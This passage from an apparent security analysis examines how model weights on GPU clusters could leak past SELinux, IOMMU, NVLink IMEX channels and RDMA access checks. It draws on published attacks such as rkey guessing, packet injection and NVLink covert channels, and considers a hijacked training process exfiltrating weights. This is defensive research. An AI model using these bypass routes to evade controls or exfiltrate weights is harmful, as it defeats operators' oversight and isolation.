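The older method uses `nvidia-peermem`, a kernel module that connects NVIDIA's GPU driver to the kernel's RDMA code. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 42. GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, the module needs either a patched kernel or Mellanox's driver package, and root must load it manually.

NVIDIA's driver originally controlled this method with two numbers called tokens, which a program obtained for its GPU memory. Anyone who had the tokens could map that memory. One token was a random 64-bit number so that an attacker could not guess it. Since 2014, programs have been able to omit the tokens, and the driver then accepts only the process that owns the memory. NVIDIA has deprecated the tokens but, according to its guide, still supports them.

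The newer method uses dma-buf, a general Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between devices. The program requests a file descriptor from NVIDIA's CUDA library that represents a range of GPU memory. It then passes the descriptor to `ibv_reg_dmabuf_mr()` with an offset, a length and the access permissions, as the Linux manual page *ibv_reg_mr(3)* describes. The RNIC's driver uses the descriptor to get the addresses it needs.

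This method works with a standard kernel and needs no `nvidia-peermem`. For Ubuntu's 6.8 and later kernels, Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths* lists the required versions as CUDA 11.7, the open-source variant of GPU driver 515 and, for machine learning, NCCL 2.13.4. An administrator therefore cannot prevent GPUDirect RDMA just by leaving `nvidia-peermem` unloaded. SELinux's `ioctl` rule for the RDMA device cannot block the registration of GPU memory alone, because it also covers the registration of main memory.

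| | nvidia-peermem | dma-buf |
|---|---|---|
| What the program passes to register memory | A GPU address | A file descriptor |
| Who can register the memory | The process that owns it, or one with its tokens | Any process with the descriptor |
| Kernel support | A patched kernel or Mellanox's drivers, plus the module | A standard kernel |
| SELinux check on the buffer itself | None | One, if a process with a different label receives the descriptor |

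### SELinux and the dma-buf descriptor

SELinux already handles file descriptors, so it might seem able to control GPU memory that dma-buf shares through them. A process can send a descriptor to another process on the same machine through a Unix socket, and a hook runs when the second process receives it.

In 2015, Seung-Woo Kim, an engineer at Samsung, found that Smack, another Linux MAC system, blocked this kind of sharing for dma-bufs. He proposed that the kernel skip the hook for "private" inodes, which the kernel creates for its own use and does not label. Smalley (2015) objected in *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list, that no security module could then check the descriptor at all. He explained that SELinux first checks whether the receiver may use descriptors that belong to the other process's domain, a permission called `fd use`, and then checks the inode unless it is private.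 Smack got its own exemption through Kim's patch *Smack*, which made the module ignore private inodes both when a process receives a dma-buf and when it uses one.

Dma-buf inodes still appear to be private. *dma buf* (Semwal, 2011), the kernel source file that implements the mechanism, creates them with `alloc_anon_inode()` and, as of April 2026, does not clear the private flag afterwards. Garg's *[PATCH V3] fs*, a kernel patch from June 2025, fixed the same omission for "secret memory", which a program can hide from most of the kernel. The flag had caused SELinux to skip its checks there. The patch does not mention dma-bufs, but the same reasoning applies to them.

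That leaves `fd use`. Suppose a process of type `relay_t` can use the RNIC but cannot read `weights_t` files. A hijacked training process loads the weights onto the GPU and tries to pass `relay_t` a descriptor for that memory. SELinux blocks this unless the policy contains the following rule:

```
allow relay_t trainer_t:fd use;
```

The rule covers every descriptor that `trainer_t` creates. An administrator might add it so that the two programs can share a log file, but it also lets them share GPU memory through a dma-buf. SELinux checks a file's own label as well as the descriptor, but it skips that second check for a dma-buf.

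Even this check rarely matters in ordinary use, because a training process usually registers its own GPU memory and so never sends the descriptor to another process. When it registers the buffer, the kernel converts the descriptor with `dma_buf_get()`. In Semwal's file, this function checks only that the descriptor is valid and refers to a dma-buf, and it calls no LSM hook.

A fix like Garg's would let administrators give dma-bufs their own type and decide which domains may receive them. The secret memory fix required few policy changes. Paul Moore, who maintains SELinux, found that the test policy needed extra permissions. Chris PeBenito counted 34 relevant rules in the SELinux reference policy and thought only four might break. A dma-buf fix would probably cause more trouble, because desktop programs routinely use dma-bufs to pass images to the display. The new type would also describe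 only the buffer, not its contents, and registration would need its own hook.

Dma-buf makes auditing easier. All dma-bufs once shared one inode, so an administrator could count a process's descriptors but not see how large the buffers were or whether two descriptors referred to the same one. Hackmann and Feng (2019) proposed giving each buffer its own inode. The current kernel does so, and it also reports the size of the buffer behind each open descriptor and the driver that created it. But a program can close the descriptor after registering the buffer with the RNIC, and the buffer then no longer appears among the process's open descriptors even though the RNIC continues to use the memory.

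Kernel developers are still working on permissions for dma-bufs. In May 2026, Esteve (2026), in *[PATCH 1/2] dma-buf*, noted that a program with read and write access to a buffer could not give another program a read-only view, and proposed a way to do so. This would protect weights from tampering but not from theft, which requires only read access. The same month, Esteve (2026), in *[PATCH RFC 4/5] selinux*, proposed an SELinux check on which processes may charge the memory for new dma-bufs to another process's cgroup. This check concerns memory quotas and would not restrict who can read a buffer.

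### The IOMMU and PCIe access control services

An IOMMU is hardware that translates the addresses devices use, according to tables that the kernel writes. It blocks a device from reaching any address the kernel has not mapped for that device.

IOMMU protection normally applies to a whole device. Two programs that share an RNIC also share its IOMMU table, so the IOMMU cannot stop one program's QP from reaching the other's memory. The RNIC has to do that with its own records of memory regions. The IOMMU helps protect against a card that is faulty or under an attacker's control. It also separates virtual machines, each of which can have its own real or virtual card.

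According to NVIDIA's guide, GPUDirect RDMA requires all devices to use the same physical addresses, so administrators should disable the IOMMU or set it to pass-through, which leaves addresses unchanged. With either setting, the IOMMU no longer confines the RNIC to registered memory, and only the card's own checks keep it out of the rest of main memory.

Operators can often keep the IOMMU on despite this requirement, though transfers may be slower. The same guide describes a function, added in CUDA 8.0, for machines on which devices and the processor use different addresses. The dma-buf method also supplies addresses that the GPU's driver has mapped for the device. Cloud providers offer GPUDirect RDMA inside virtual machines, where the IOMMU has to translate addresses.

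Even a working IOMMU can miss traffic between two devices. The IOMMU sits near the processor, while an RNIC and a GPU often connect to the same PCIe switch, which can pass data directly between them. PCIe access control services (ACS), which are optional features of switches and ports, can reject a request that carries another device's identity, block traffic between particular ports, or send all traffic between devices towards the processor so that the IOMMU can check it.

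The detour is slow. According to NVIDIA, GPUDirect RDMA is fastest when only PCIe switches lie between the two devices. A route through the processor performs worse, and on some processors it severely limits reads. A route across two processors may be extremely slow or unreliable. For NCCL, NVIDIA therefore advises operators to turn ACS off on the switches of physical machines. Virtual machines need ACS for isolation, so NVIDIA recommends Address Translation Services (ATS) for them to recover the speed. With ATS, a card requests a translation from the IOMMU once, stores it, and marks its later requests as already translated. The switch can then send them straight to the GPU. As with RDMA, the hardware reuses the result of an earlier check, so the scheme depends on the card to mark only requests that use addresses the IOMMU gave it.

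Turning off the IOMMU and ACS removes a barrier against a compromised card or another virtual machine. It does not affect whether a training process can send its own weights, because the kernel would have mapped that memory for the RNIC anyway.

### Transfers started by the GPU

In the transfers above, a program on the processor still controls what the RNIC sends. Training and serving large models can involve many small transfers whose timing depends on the GPU's results, and waiting for the processor each time is slow. GPU-initiated communication lets the GPU control the RNIC instead.

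NVIDIA's PeerDirect documentation describes PeerDirect Async, in which the host program prepares a sequence of network operations and the GPU carries it out by controlling the RNIC directly. With NVIDIA's NVSHMEM library, code running on the GPU can write its own requests into a QP's send queue and then signal the RNIC to process them. The GPU code can choose the address, length and destination QP when it sends each request, but only within the memory and connections that the host program has set up.

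A host process still does the setup, subject to the kernel's usual checks, and must also give the GPU access to the RNIC's control registers. SELinux has no label for the code running on the GPU, and that code acts with whatever access the host process obtained.

Requests posted by the GPU change little for the kernel, which did not check individual transfers before, but they bypass security tools that run in the host program. For example, a tool that intercepts calls to `libibverbs` can record or refuse each transfer that the program posts, but it never receives the requests that the GPU posts. An operator has to inspect those requests in the RNIC or further along the network, or else restrict what the program can set up.

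### Reading files straight into GPU memory

GPUDirect Storage applies the same idea to disks. A storage device writes a file's contents into GPU memory through the PCIe window, so the data never pass through main memory. The kernel keeps more control than with RDMA, because the program has to name a file.

The program opens the file with the `open` system call, so SELinux makes its usual check, and a process that may not read `weights_t` files gets no descriptor. The program then passes the descriptor to NVIDIA's cuFile library to read part of the file into a GPU buffer. This request normally enters the kernel too, because only the file system records which disk blocks belong to the file and whether they have moved. An RDMA read needs no such lookup because the remote program supplies a memory address that the RNIC can translate by itself.

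During a GPUDirect Storage read, the kernel handles both the labelled file and the GPU buffer that will receive its contents. At that point it could record that the buffer now holds `weights_t` data, but Linux has no labels for GPU memory. Once the read finishes, the process can register the buffer with the RNIC like any other buffer.

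## Transfers between accelerators over NVLink and similar links

With GPUDirect RDMA, data still passes between GPUs through a network card, whose records of QPs and memory regions limit what each program can reach. GPUs in the same machine or rack can often exchange data without the card. NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link between GPUs, lets code on one GPU load from and store to another GPU's memory much as it does with its own, so the program needs no QP or rkey and posts no transfer requests.

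NVLink used to connect only the GPUs inside one server. In the GB200 NVL72 it connects a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Overview* of multi-node NVLink describes the rack as 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine trays of switches. Each compute tray normally runs its own copy of Linux, so a GPU can read memory that a different kernel manages. NVIDIA gives the speed as 1.8 TB/s for each GPU, or 0.9 TB/s in each direction, so a 1 GB tensor takes about a millisecond to cross the rack.

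### Sharing memory inside one machine

A single program that controls several GPUs can call `cudaEnablePeerAccess`. According to *Virtual Memory Management*, a chapter of NVIDIA's CUDA programming guide, this call lets a second GPU use all memory that the program has allocated, or later allocates, with `cudaMalloc`. SELinux has no access between processes to control here, because the same process owns the memory on both GPUs.

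Two processes have to arrange the sharing step by step:

1. Process A allocates GPU memory with `cuMemCreate` and states which kinds of handle it may export.
2. A exports a handle that represents the allocation.
3. A sends the handle to process B.
4. B imports the handle.
5. B reserves a range of addresses and maps the memory there with `cuMemMap`.
6. B calls `cuMemSetAccess` to let its GPU use that range.

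Code on B's GPU can then read and write A's buffer until B removes the mapping. In the last step, B sets access rights for a GPU on its own mapping, so these rights do not restrict which processes may share the memory. After the mapping, only the GPU's page tables limit access, much as the CPU's page tables do for a memory-mapped file.

### Reading memory on another machine

Sharing across the rack requires an additional kind of address. A program uses virtual addresses, which a GPU normally translates into physical addresses in its own memory. When A exports memory, the driver gives that memory a fabric address, which works across the NVLink network. On B's machine, the driver maps a virtual address to this fabric address. When B's GPU reads from the virtual address, its hardware detects that the page belongs to another GPU and sends NVLink packets to fetch the data.

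B's driver has to get the mapping details from A's machine. NVIDIA's Internode Memory Exchange service (IMEX), a privileged background program on each machine, sends these details over ordinary TCP connections but does not carry the tensors.

| Step | System call | SELinux check |
|---|---|---|
| A allocates GPU memory and exports a handle | Yes | On the device files only |
| A sends the handle to B | Yes, if it uses an ordinary socket | As for any connection |
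| B imports the handle | Yes | On the device files only |
| The IMEX services exchange the mapping details | Yes | On the services' own sockets |
| B maps the memory and sets access rights | Yes | On the device files only |
| B's GPU reads 1 GB | No | No |

A firewall or SELinux rule can block the IMEX connection, but SELinux would check the label of the IMEX service, not the program requesting the memory. An administrator could therefore stop two machines from sharing GPU memory, but could not use this check to block `server_t` while allowing `trainer_t`.

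The final read generates millions of packets. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found in *NVBleed* that a packet on the first two generations of NVLink carries at most 256 bytes of data, so 1 GB takes about 3.9 million packets. They had to work out the second generation's format by experiment because NVIDIA had not documented it. An operator can add its own filter to an Ethernet network, but NVLink packets travel over NVIDIA's links and switches in a format that outsiders only partly know.

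### File descriptors and fabric handles

The handle that A sends to B can be a file descriptor or a fabric handle, and the kernel can check only the descriptor.

| | File descriptor | Fabric handle |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A reference to an open file in the kernel's records | An array of bytes |
| Where it works | Within one operating system | On one machine or across machines |
| How A sends it | Through a Unix socket, as a special message to the kernel | By any means |
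| SELinux check when B receives it | `fd use` | None on the handle itself |
| What else B needs | Access to the GPU's device files | The same, and access to A's IMEX channel |

NVIDIA's example code sends a fabric handle as plain bytes with `MPI_Send`, a standard function for passing messages between parallel programs. The kernel cannot distinguish those bytes from the program's other messages. A process could also write the handle to a log file for another process to read. NVIDIA's *CUmemFabricHandle_v1* defines the handle as opaque, so programs are not supposed to interpret its contents.

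NVIDIA ties each fabric handle to an IMEX channel, a device file that both the exporting and importing processes must be able to access, so knowing the handle's bytes is not enough to use the memory. The check that SELinux could make on a file descriptor therefore applies to the channel instead.

Fabric handles can also bypass the descriptor check on a single machine. A reply apparently from an NVIDIA engineer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *cuDeviceGetAttribute shows i can use fabric handle, but actually i cannot* explains that single-machine use requires a channel but no running IMEX service. A program can request both kinds of handle for the same allocation, and NCCL code quoted in the thread requests fabric support first. If `trainer_t` and `relay_t` can both open the same channel, denying `relay_t` the `fd use` permission will not stop them from sharing GPU memory.

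The gap existed before fabric handles. According to the documentation of the third-party library *atomr-accel-cuda 0.4.2*, CUDA's earlier method of sharing memory between processes on one machine uses an opaque 64-byte handle, which a program can send over a socket or write to a shared file.

### NVLink partitions

Everything that NVLink connects forms an NVLink domain, which an administrator can divide into partitions. NVIDIA (2025) describes a partition as a hardware isolation boundary. Control software sets the routing and fabric addresses so that a GPU's memory requests stay inside its partition. Each GPU belongs to at most one partition at a time, and partitions do not share links.

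This resembles InfiniBand, and NVIDIA explains that the service that configures the NVLink switches comes from InfiniBand's subnet manager. But an InfiniBand port can belong to several partitions, so SELinux can check which one a process chooses. An NVLink partition applies to the whole GPU, so processes that use the same GPU are always in the same partition and make no choice that SELinux could check.

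By default, a single partition covers all 72 GPUs in the rack. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* suggests keeping it in most cases unless a workload has strong security requirements. The control software automatically adds GPUs to the default partition as it discovers them, but if the partition identifies GPUs by serial-style IDs, this stops once an administrator changes the partitions. If an administrator sets `MNNVL_ENABLE_DEFAULT_PARTITION` to 0, no GPUs can share memory over the rack's NVLink network until someone creates a partition for them.

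Separate partitions isolate jobs more strongly than software checks on each machine, but they make it harder to keep every GPU busy. NVIDIA argues that static partitions would "drastically inhibit resource utilization". CoreWeave, a cloud provider, uses one partition for the entire rack in its full-rack deployments. Jobs that share a partition depend on IMEX to keep them apart.

### IMEX domains and channels

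An IMEX domain is a group of machines whose IMEX services communicate with each other. An administrator or job scheduler lists the machines' addresses in `nodes_config.cfg`. NVIDIA's *Deployment Models* describes creating one domain for everything on the NVLink network, one for each partition, or one for each job. The services compare their lists at startup, and initialisation fails if they differ.

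NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* recommends a separate domain for each job, so that one user's job cannot read the memory of another user's job on another machine. It also shows output from IMEX's status tool, including an authentication state that applies only "if GSSAPI enabled". GSSAPI is a standard interface for authentication, so the wording suggests that the services do not have to authenticate each other.

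Within a domain, IMEX channels separate users. A channel is a device file such as `/dev/nvidia-caps-imex-channels/channel1`. According to NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels*, the driver finds the lowest-numbered channel a user can access and uses it for all of that user's operations. The forum reply describes this as a per-user model, in which all of a user's processes can share memory through that user's channel. A process without access to the right channel gets an error when it tries to create or import a fabric handle.

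### Two users on two nodes

Adapting NVIDIA's example, suppose `user1` and `user2` both run jobs on nodes A and B, which belong to the same IMEX domain. The administrator gives them separate channels with these permissions:

```
Node A
crw-------  1 user1  grp1  234, 1  channel1
crw-------  1 user2  grp2  234, 2  channel2

Node B
crw-------  1 user1  grp1  236, 1  channel1
crw-------  1 user2  grp2  236, 2  channel2
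```

The letter `c` marks a device file, and `rw-------` lets only its owner read and write it. The number before the comma identifies the driver and can differ between machines. The number after it is the channel.

If one of `user1`'s processes exports memory on node A, another of `user1`'s processes can import it on node B, because both use channel 1. A process that `user2` runs on node B uses channel 2, so the driver refuses the import even if the process has a copy of the handle.

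Now suppose both nodes also have a default channel that everyone can use:

```
crw-rw-rw-  1 root  root  234, 0  channel0
```

Channel 0 is now the lowest channel that either user can access, so the driver uses it for both. Their private channels have no effect, and `user2` can import `user1`'s memory after obtaining a handle. The driver creates the file for channel 0 automatically if an administrator turns on `NVreg_CreateImexChannel0`, a setting meant for single-user systems. NVIDIA recommends deleting the file or denying both users access to it.

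These permissions are discretionary, so `user1` can change them on `channel1`. If `user1` opened the file to everyone on both nodes, it would become the lowest channel that `user2` could access, and `user2`'s programs would start to use it. This is an inference from NVIDIA's rule and ordinary Linux permissions, not a reported attack. An administrator could prevent `user1` from changing the permissions by making root the owner and giving each user access through a private group.

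### SELinux labels on channel files

NVIDIA's instructions mention file permissions and cgroups, but not SELinux. Since a channel is a device file, an administrator should be able to label it and write a rule such as:

```
allow trainer_t train_imex_t:chr_file { open read write };
```

Without a similar rule for `server_t`, a serving process could not open the channel, even if the same user ran both programs. The file's owner could not override the policy by changing the file's permissions. Labels would therefore add restrictions that the per-user model lacks.

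This conclusion is also an inference, because it assumes that a process must open the channel with an ordinary system call, which runs an SELinux hook. NVIDIA's statement that cgroups can control access to channels supports that assumption, because the kernel applies cgroup device rules when a process opens a device. An administrator should still test the conclusion, including whether the driver moves on to the next channel when SELinux denies the lowest one.

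A channel label, like a partition label on InfiniBand, would not restrict which data a process shares, so a hijacked training process could export weights to any process on the same channel. A later policy change would probably not affect existing mappings, because the check would happen only during setup. The administrator could stop the IMEX service, but AWS warns that restarting it disrupts every other job on the same machines.

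### How Slurm assigns channels

The Slurm scheduler assigns jobs to machines in many supercomputers and AI clusters. Its developer, SchedMD, provides an optional plugin that gives each job its own channel. According to SchedMD's *switch_nvidia_imex.c*, the plugin manages 2,048 channels by default and reserves channel 0. It assigns the lowest free channel to a new job and releases it when the job ends. Two jobs by the same user therefore get different channels, which is stricter than NVIDIA's per-user model. A job can also request a separate channel for each of its segments (groups of machines within the job).

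In SchedMD's *imex_device.c*, Slurm gives the job's processes on each machine a private view of the file system, places an empty directory over the one that normally holds the channels, and creates a single channel file in it. Any user may open this file, but processes in other jobs cannot see it. The separation depends on this private view and on ordinary processes lacking the privilege to create device files for other channels.

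SELinux labels would be awkward to combine with this plugin. The plugin creates a new file for each job without labeling it, so the policy's defaults for new files would apply. Those defaults would probably give every job's channel the same type unless the administrator extended the plugin.

### Kubernetes ComputeDomains

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, assigns channels through an object called a ComputeDomain, which represents the machines that run one workload. In the default mode, NVIDIA's driver for Kubernetes starts a separate set of IMEX services for each ComputeDomain, so each workload has its own IMEX domain as well as a channel. When a container claims a channel, the driver adds that channel's device file to the container.

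The isolation reduces usable capacity. Each machine can run only one IMEX service, so NVIDIA's 25.8.0 release allowed only one ComputeDomain per machine. If a workload uses six GPUs on machines with four each, at least two other GPUs cannot join another ComputeDomain. In the worst case, the workload uses one GPU on each of six machines, and the other 18 GPUs on those machines cannot join another ComputeDomain.

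Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* documentation, last updated in July 2026, also describes a host-managed mode, in which the administrator runs the IMEX services. In this mode, every workload receives channel 0, which all ComputeDomains in the same IMEX domain share. Customers with separate ComputeDomains in a single rack-wide IMEX domain would therefore share a channel, though an operator might expect them to be isolated.

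### What a wrong assignment permits

| Mistake | Consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can open channel 0 | Users can import each other's exported memory | Documented by NVIDIA |
| On node B, `user2` gets channel 1 | `user2`'s processes on B can import `user1`'s memory from A | Inferred from the rule that both sides need the same channel |
| Customers share an IMEX domain in host-managed mode | Customers can import each other's exported memory | Kubernetes documents the shared channel; the consequence is inferred |

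In each case, the importer still needs a handle and cannot reach memory that no process has exported. An operator should not rely on handles staying secret, though, because programs send them as ordinary data and NVIDIA presents the channel as the isolation mechanism. Some mistakes are easier to notice because they stop legitimate sharing. For example, NVIDIA warns that inconsistent channel assignments can cause "ILLEGAL STATE" errors when programs import memory from another machine.

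### Leakage between users of shared links

Even when permissions are correct, traffic between GPUs may leak information. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. They found that one user could learn about another's transfers from delays on a shared link and from NVIDIA's performance counters, which count the data crossing the link. The counters revealed the amount and direction of the traffic, but not its contents.

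Within one virtual machine, this was enough for an attacker to tell which of 18 applications, including deep learning models, a victim was running. The F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was as high as 97.78%. The attacker could also tell which of 50 characters a victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with a score of 91.56%.

The Blender attack also worked between virtual machines on Google Cloud, with a score above 88%. The two machines had separate GPUs and did not communicate, but an unused NVLink connection joined the GPUs. The attacker needed access to performance counters, which an NVIDIA driver update had let administrators restrict. Cloud customers could regain access by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine, regardless of the victim's driver version.

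Zhang and colleagues also built a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs communicate by deliberately slowing the link. It carried 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. At that speed, copying 1 GB of weights would take more than 31 hours even without correcting errors, and a terabyte would take about three and a half years. The channel is much more practical for stealing a password or an encryption key than for stealing a large model.

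The experiments covered only the first two generations of NVLink, and the paper leaves NVSwitch, the switch that connects GPUs in newer systems, to future work. On a GB200, separate partitions should prevent this kind of leakage because they do not share links. Jobs in the same partition may still compete for switches and links, so IMEX channels alone might not prevent the leakage. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting access to the counters and making the GPU's clock less precise.

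### AMD, UALink and Google's TPUs

Other makers' links raise the same questions about who may create a mapping and whether anything checks it later. AMD, Intel and other companies are developing UALink, an open competitor to NVLink that also lets accelerators read and write each other's memory directly. A kernel would again have to apply its policy during setup. Each maker's driver and management software, not the link standard alone, determine whether a system checks the user, the process's SELinux label or only the machine.

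AMD's existing GPU software has functions for exporting and opening memory handles that closely follow CUDA's older ones. Google connects its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, with its own link and rents them in groups called slices. A customer's Linux policy can control which local processes open the TPU devices, but Google's infrastructure decides which chips belong to a slice. Either system may lack an equivalent of IMEX's per-user channels.

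## Known weaknesses in RDMA's own access control

After setup, an RNIC accepts or drops each packet by comparing numbers in the packet with its own records. An attacker who can supply the right numbers can therefore bypass the kernel's earlier access decisions. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that attackers could often do this on the tested cards.

### The numbers in each packet

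| Number | Size | What it is meant to prevent | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QP number | 24 bits | Delivery to the wrong connection | Both ends of the connection |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | Lost, repeated or reordered packets | Both ends of the connection |
| rkey | 32 bits | Access to memory that the program did not offer | Every program that has received it |
| PKey | 16 bits | Traffic between partitions | Every machine in the partition |

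*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) describes the order in which an RNIC checks a packet. The card first verifies the checksums, then the QP number together with the sender's network address, and then the sequence number. For a one-sided read or write, it checks the rkey last.

The QP number and sequence number exist to deliver data correctly, and only the rkey and PKey control access. None of the four is a cryptographic secret. A sender with a cryptographic key uses it to compute a code over each packet but never transmits the key, so someone who copies a packet cannot use it to make a different one. An RDMA packet contains the numbers themselves. Heer and colleagues note that RoCEv2 has no encryption of its own and exposes both headers and payloads. Anyone who can read the packets can copy the numbers, and anyone can compute the checksums.

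The rkey is the most sensitive of the four because, as *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) points out, the RNIC requires no higher-level authentication from a program that presents it.

Protection domains also limit who can use an rkey. A protection domain is a container that a program creates before its memory regions and QPs, according to slides from the Linux networking conference NetDev. The RNIC refuses a request if the QP and the memory region belong to different domains.

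Many programs gain little from this because they put everything in one domain. Suppose a server holds the weights of two models in separate memory regions, and gives each of two clients the rkey for one of them. If both regions and both QPs are in the same domain, the server's RNIC will let either client read either model, as long as the client has the rkey for it. With a separate domain for each client, the RNIC would reject the other model's rkey even if a client obtained it.

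### ReDMArk and predictable numbers

In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) studied whether attackers could obtain or guess the numbers. Taranov's slides list four attacker models in the study, including an attacker inside the network and someone with root on another machine who forges packets.

The code that Taranov and Rothenberger published with the study lists ten vulnerabilities, six of which make the numbers easier to predict:

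- Cards generate rkeys with too little randomness.
- The rkey generator starts from the same state each time.
- Programs share one rkey generator, so a program can register its own memory and learn roughly which rkeys others have.
- Successive memory regions get consecutive addresses.
- QP numbers count upwards.
- Some connections start from a fixed sequence number.

The other four are lack of encryption and authentication, limited means of detecting attacks, use of a single protection domain for all QPs, and implicit on-demand paging. Implicit on-demand paging lets a program open its whole address space to the RNIC through one registration, so an attacker with the rkey can target far more memory.

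The researchers used these weaknesses in six attacks. They injected packets into other programs' connections, accessed memory without authorisation, and broke connections by putting QPs into an error state. They also used up a server's QPs, slowed other users by exhausting the card's resources, and used RDMA to assist other attacks.

Tsai (2019) had already plotted the keys that three generations of Mellanox cards, ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5, assigned to about 5,000 successive memory regions. The plot's scale goes up to only 3 million, less than 0.1% of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values.

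The structure of the rkey helps explain this. According to the Linux manual page *ibv_inc_rkey(3)*, by Dibbiny and Hadas, an rkey consists of a 24-bit index and an 8-bit tag. If a card uses the index as a position in a table and fills the table in order, most of the rkey is predictable.

In *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards of five models: Mellanox's ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx, and two from Broadcom. Every card assigned QP numbers in sequence, starting from a fixed value after a restart. That value ranged from 16 to 1,536 across the cards.

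These measurements are four to seven years old. A vendor's firmware update could change how a card assigns its numbers, so the results may not apply to a card bought in 2026.

### How much guessing the patterns save

The table compares random numbers with numbers that follow the measured patterns. It assumes that the target's card has created 1,000 QPs since it started.

| Number | Candidates if random | Candidates if predictable |
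|---|---|---|
| QP number | 16.8 million | About 2,500, or a handful if the attacker has a recent number from the same card |
| Sequence number | 16.8 million | 16.8 million if the connection manager chose it; far fewer for a new connection with a fixed start |
| rkey | 4.3 billion | One for the first region after a restart on some cards; 256,000 if the attacker can narrow the index to 1,000 values but knows nothing about the tag |

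To place a packet in someone else's connection, an attacker needs both the right QP number and the right sequence number. Each has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible values, so if both were random, there would be about 281 trillion combinations. Taranov and colleagues could try every sequence number for one QP number in 1.6 seconds on a 25 Gbps card. At that speed, trying every combination would take up to 311 days. If there were only 2,500 possible QP numbers, the search would take at most about 67 minutes, and if the QP number were known, it would take at most 1.6 seconds.

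An attacker can keep guessing sequence numbers, because the receiving card ignores a packet with a wrong one and the victim's connection continues. But ReDMArk reports that an injected request with an invalid memory address breaks the connection, and one with an invalid rkey normally does too. An attacker therefore cannot try all 4.3 billion possible rkeys on one connection.

Random rkeys would give better protection than expected from their 32-bit length, at least against attackers who cannot read the packets. If rkeys follow a pattern, an attacker may need only a few attempts to guess one. The attacker also needs the memory address, but consecutive allocation and fixed default addresses can make that predictable too.

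Linux's software version of RoCE, which lets a machine without an RNIC use the protocol, also assigned predictable rkeys. Matsuda (2022), in *RDMA/rxe*, explained that its rkeys increased with every new memory region. After 65,536 registrations, they reached a range reserved for another purpose, and valid requests began to fail. His patch addressed the sequential numbering as a reliability problem, although ReDMArk had described predictable rkeys as a security problem the year before.

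The code that checks rkeys can also have bugs. The security company Mondoo describes a recent flaw in the same software, in which the check accepted a certain kind of zero-length write. The machine then copied bytes from beyond the end of the packet into the attacker's memory region, disclosing four bytes of kernel memory per attempt. The attacker didn't have to guess anyone's rkey. Hardware RNICs do not run this code, so the flaw has little relevance to a typical AI cluster.

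### Packets do not name their source

*ReDMArk*'s packet injection required root and worked on RoCE but not on InfiniBand. *NeVerMore* removed both restrictions. With its method, an ordinary user could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the same card, including connections the kernel had created.

The attack depends on two gaps. First, a program setting up a QP specifies which remote QP to send to, and none of the tested cards checked whether another local QP was already connected there. Second, packets identify the destination QP but not the source QP. InfiniBand omits the source because a connection has exactly two ends, and the receiver records the other end during setup. If two QPs on one card send to the same destination, the receiver cannot tell their packets apart.

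On TCP, the kernel prevents this attack by writing the packet headers itself and denying ordinary users the "raw" sockets needed to write their own. RDMA programs don't need raw access for the attack, because the card writes a valid header for them.

Unusually, the kernel could address this weakness on the control path. A program passes the remote QP number through the kernel when it connects its QP, so the kernel could refuse a second connection to the same destination.

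SELinux's partition labels should limit the attack on InfiniBand. The attacker's QP must use the same PKey as the victim's connection, so a process that SELinux keeps out of a partition cannot inject packets into connections there. SELinux does not check PKeys on RoCE, so it does not limit the attack in this way there. Taranov and colleagues did not test SELinux, so this is an inference from how the partition check works.

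The attacker and the victim also have to share a physical card without virtualisation. If each had a virtual RNIC with its own network address, the receiving card should detect that the attacker's packets came from the wrong address. Taranov and colleagues say this kind of sharing is prevalent in private clusters. In AI clusters, one job often has a machine to itself, so there are fewer other users to attack. But a hijacked training process could target the machine's own services if they use the same card.

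Injection is better suited to tampering than to theft, because the receiving machine sends its replies to the victim's QP, which is the one in its records. In the experiments, the attacker's QP never received acknowledgments, and the data from an injected read would also go to the victim. An attacker who wants to steal model weights would do better to open their own connection and use a leaked or predictable rkey.

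### Consequences for networked storage

The NVMe over Fabrics (NVMe-oF) protocol lets a machine use a solid-state drive in another machine as if it were local. It often runs over RDMA. The Linux kernel can mount an ordinary file system from such a drive, with the usual permissions and SELinux labels.

Suppose a cluster keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, on such a drive. The file has the type `weights_t`, and SELinux blocks `server_t` processes from opening it. When a permitted process writes to the file, the file system turns the request into commands to write to numbered blocks on the drive, and the kernel sends them through its own RDMA connection.

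Taranov and colleagues injected write commands into that connection. The machine with the drive carried them out because the commands contain nothing that proves who sent them. An unprivileged user could therefore overwrite any block on the remote drive, including blocks of files the user had no permission to open. SELinux checks access when a process opens or writes a file, so it never checked the injected commands.

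SELinux normally stores a file's label on the same drive as the file, so an attacker who found the right block might also be able to change the label from `weights_t` to a type that `server_t` is allowed to read. The researchers did not report testing this.

Both tested implementations, the Linux kernel's and a toolkit called SPDK, accepted forged writes. The attack was more visible on Linux, where one injected packet always made the client disconnect. An SPDK client carried on and treated the reply to the forged command as the reply to its own next command.

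A second attack left the drive intact but changed what the client read from it. SPDK used a single rkey for all its buffers and placed them at a fixed default address, so an attacker could predict both and write false data into a buffer. A training job that loaded a checkpoint through SPDK could receive altered weights, and checking the drive later would not reveal the change. The Linux driver mostly resisted this attack because it registers each buffer only briefly, at an address that varies.

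The authentication protocol for NVMe-oF did not prevent either attack. It verifies the two machines when they connect but not the commands that follow, and in 2022 it worked only over TCP.

### What each attack requires

The attacks differ in how much access the attacker needs beforehand. The last column concerns IPsec over RoCE, which encrypts RoCEv2 traffic between two machines.

| Attack | Where the attacker must be | Privilege needed | Does IPsec stop it? |
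|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the numbers from passing packets | On the network path | Control of a switch or link | Yes |
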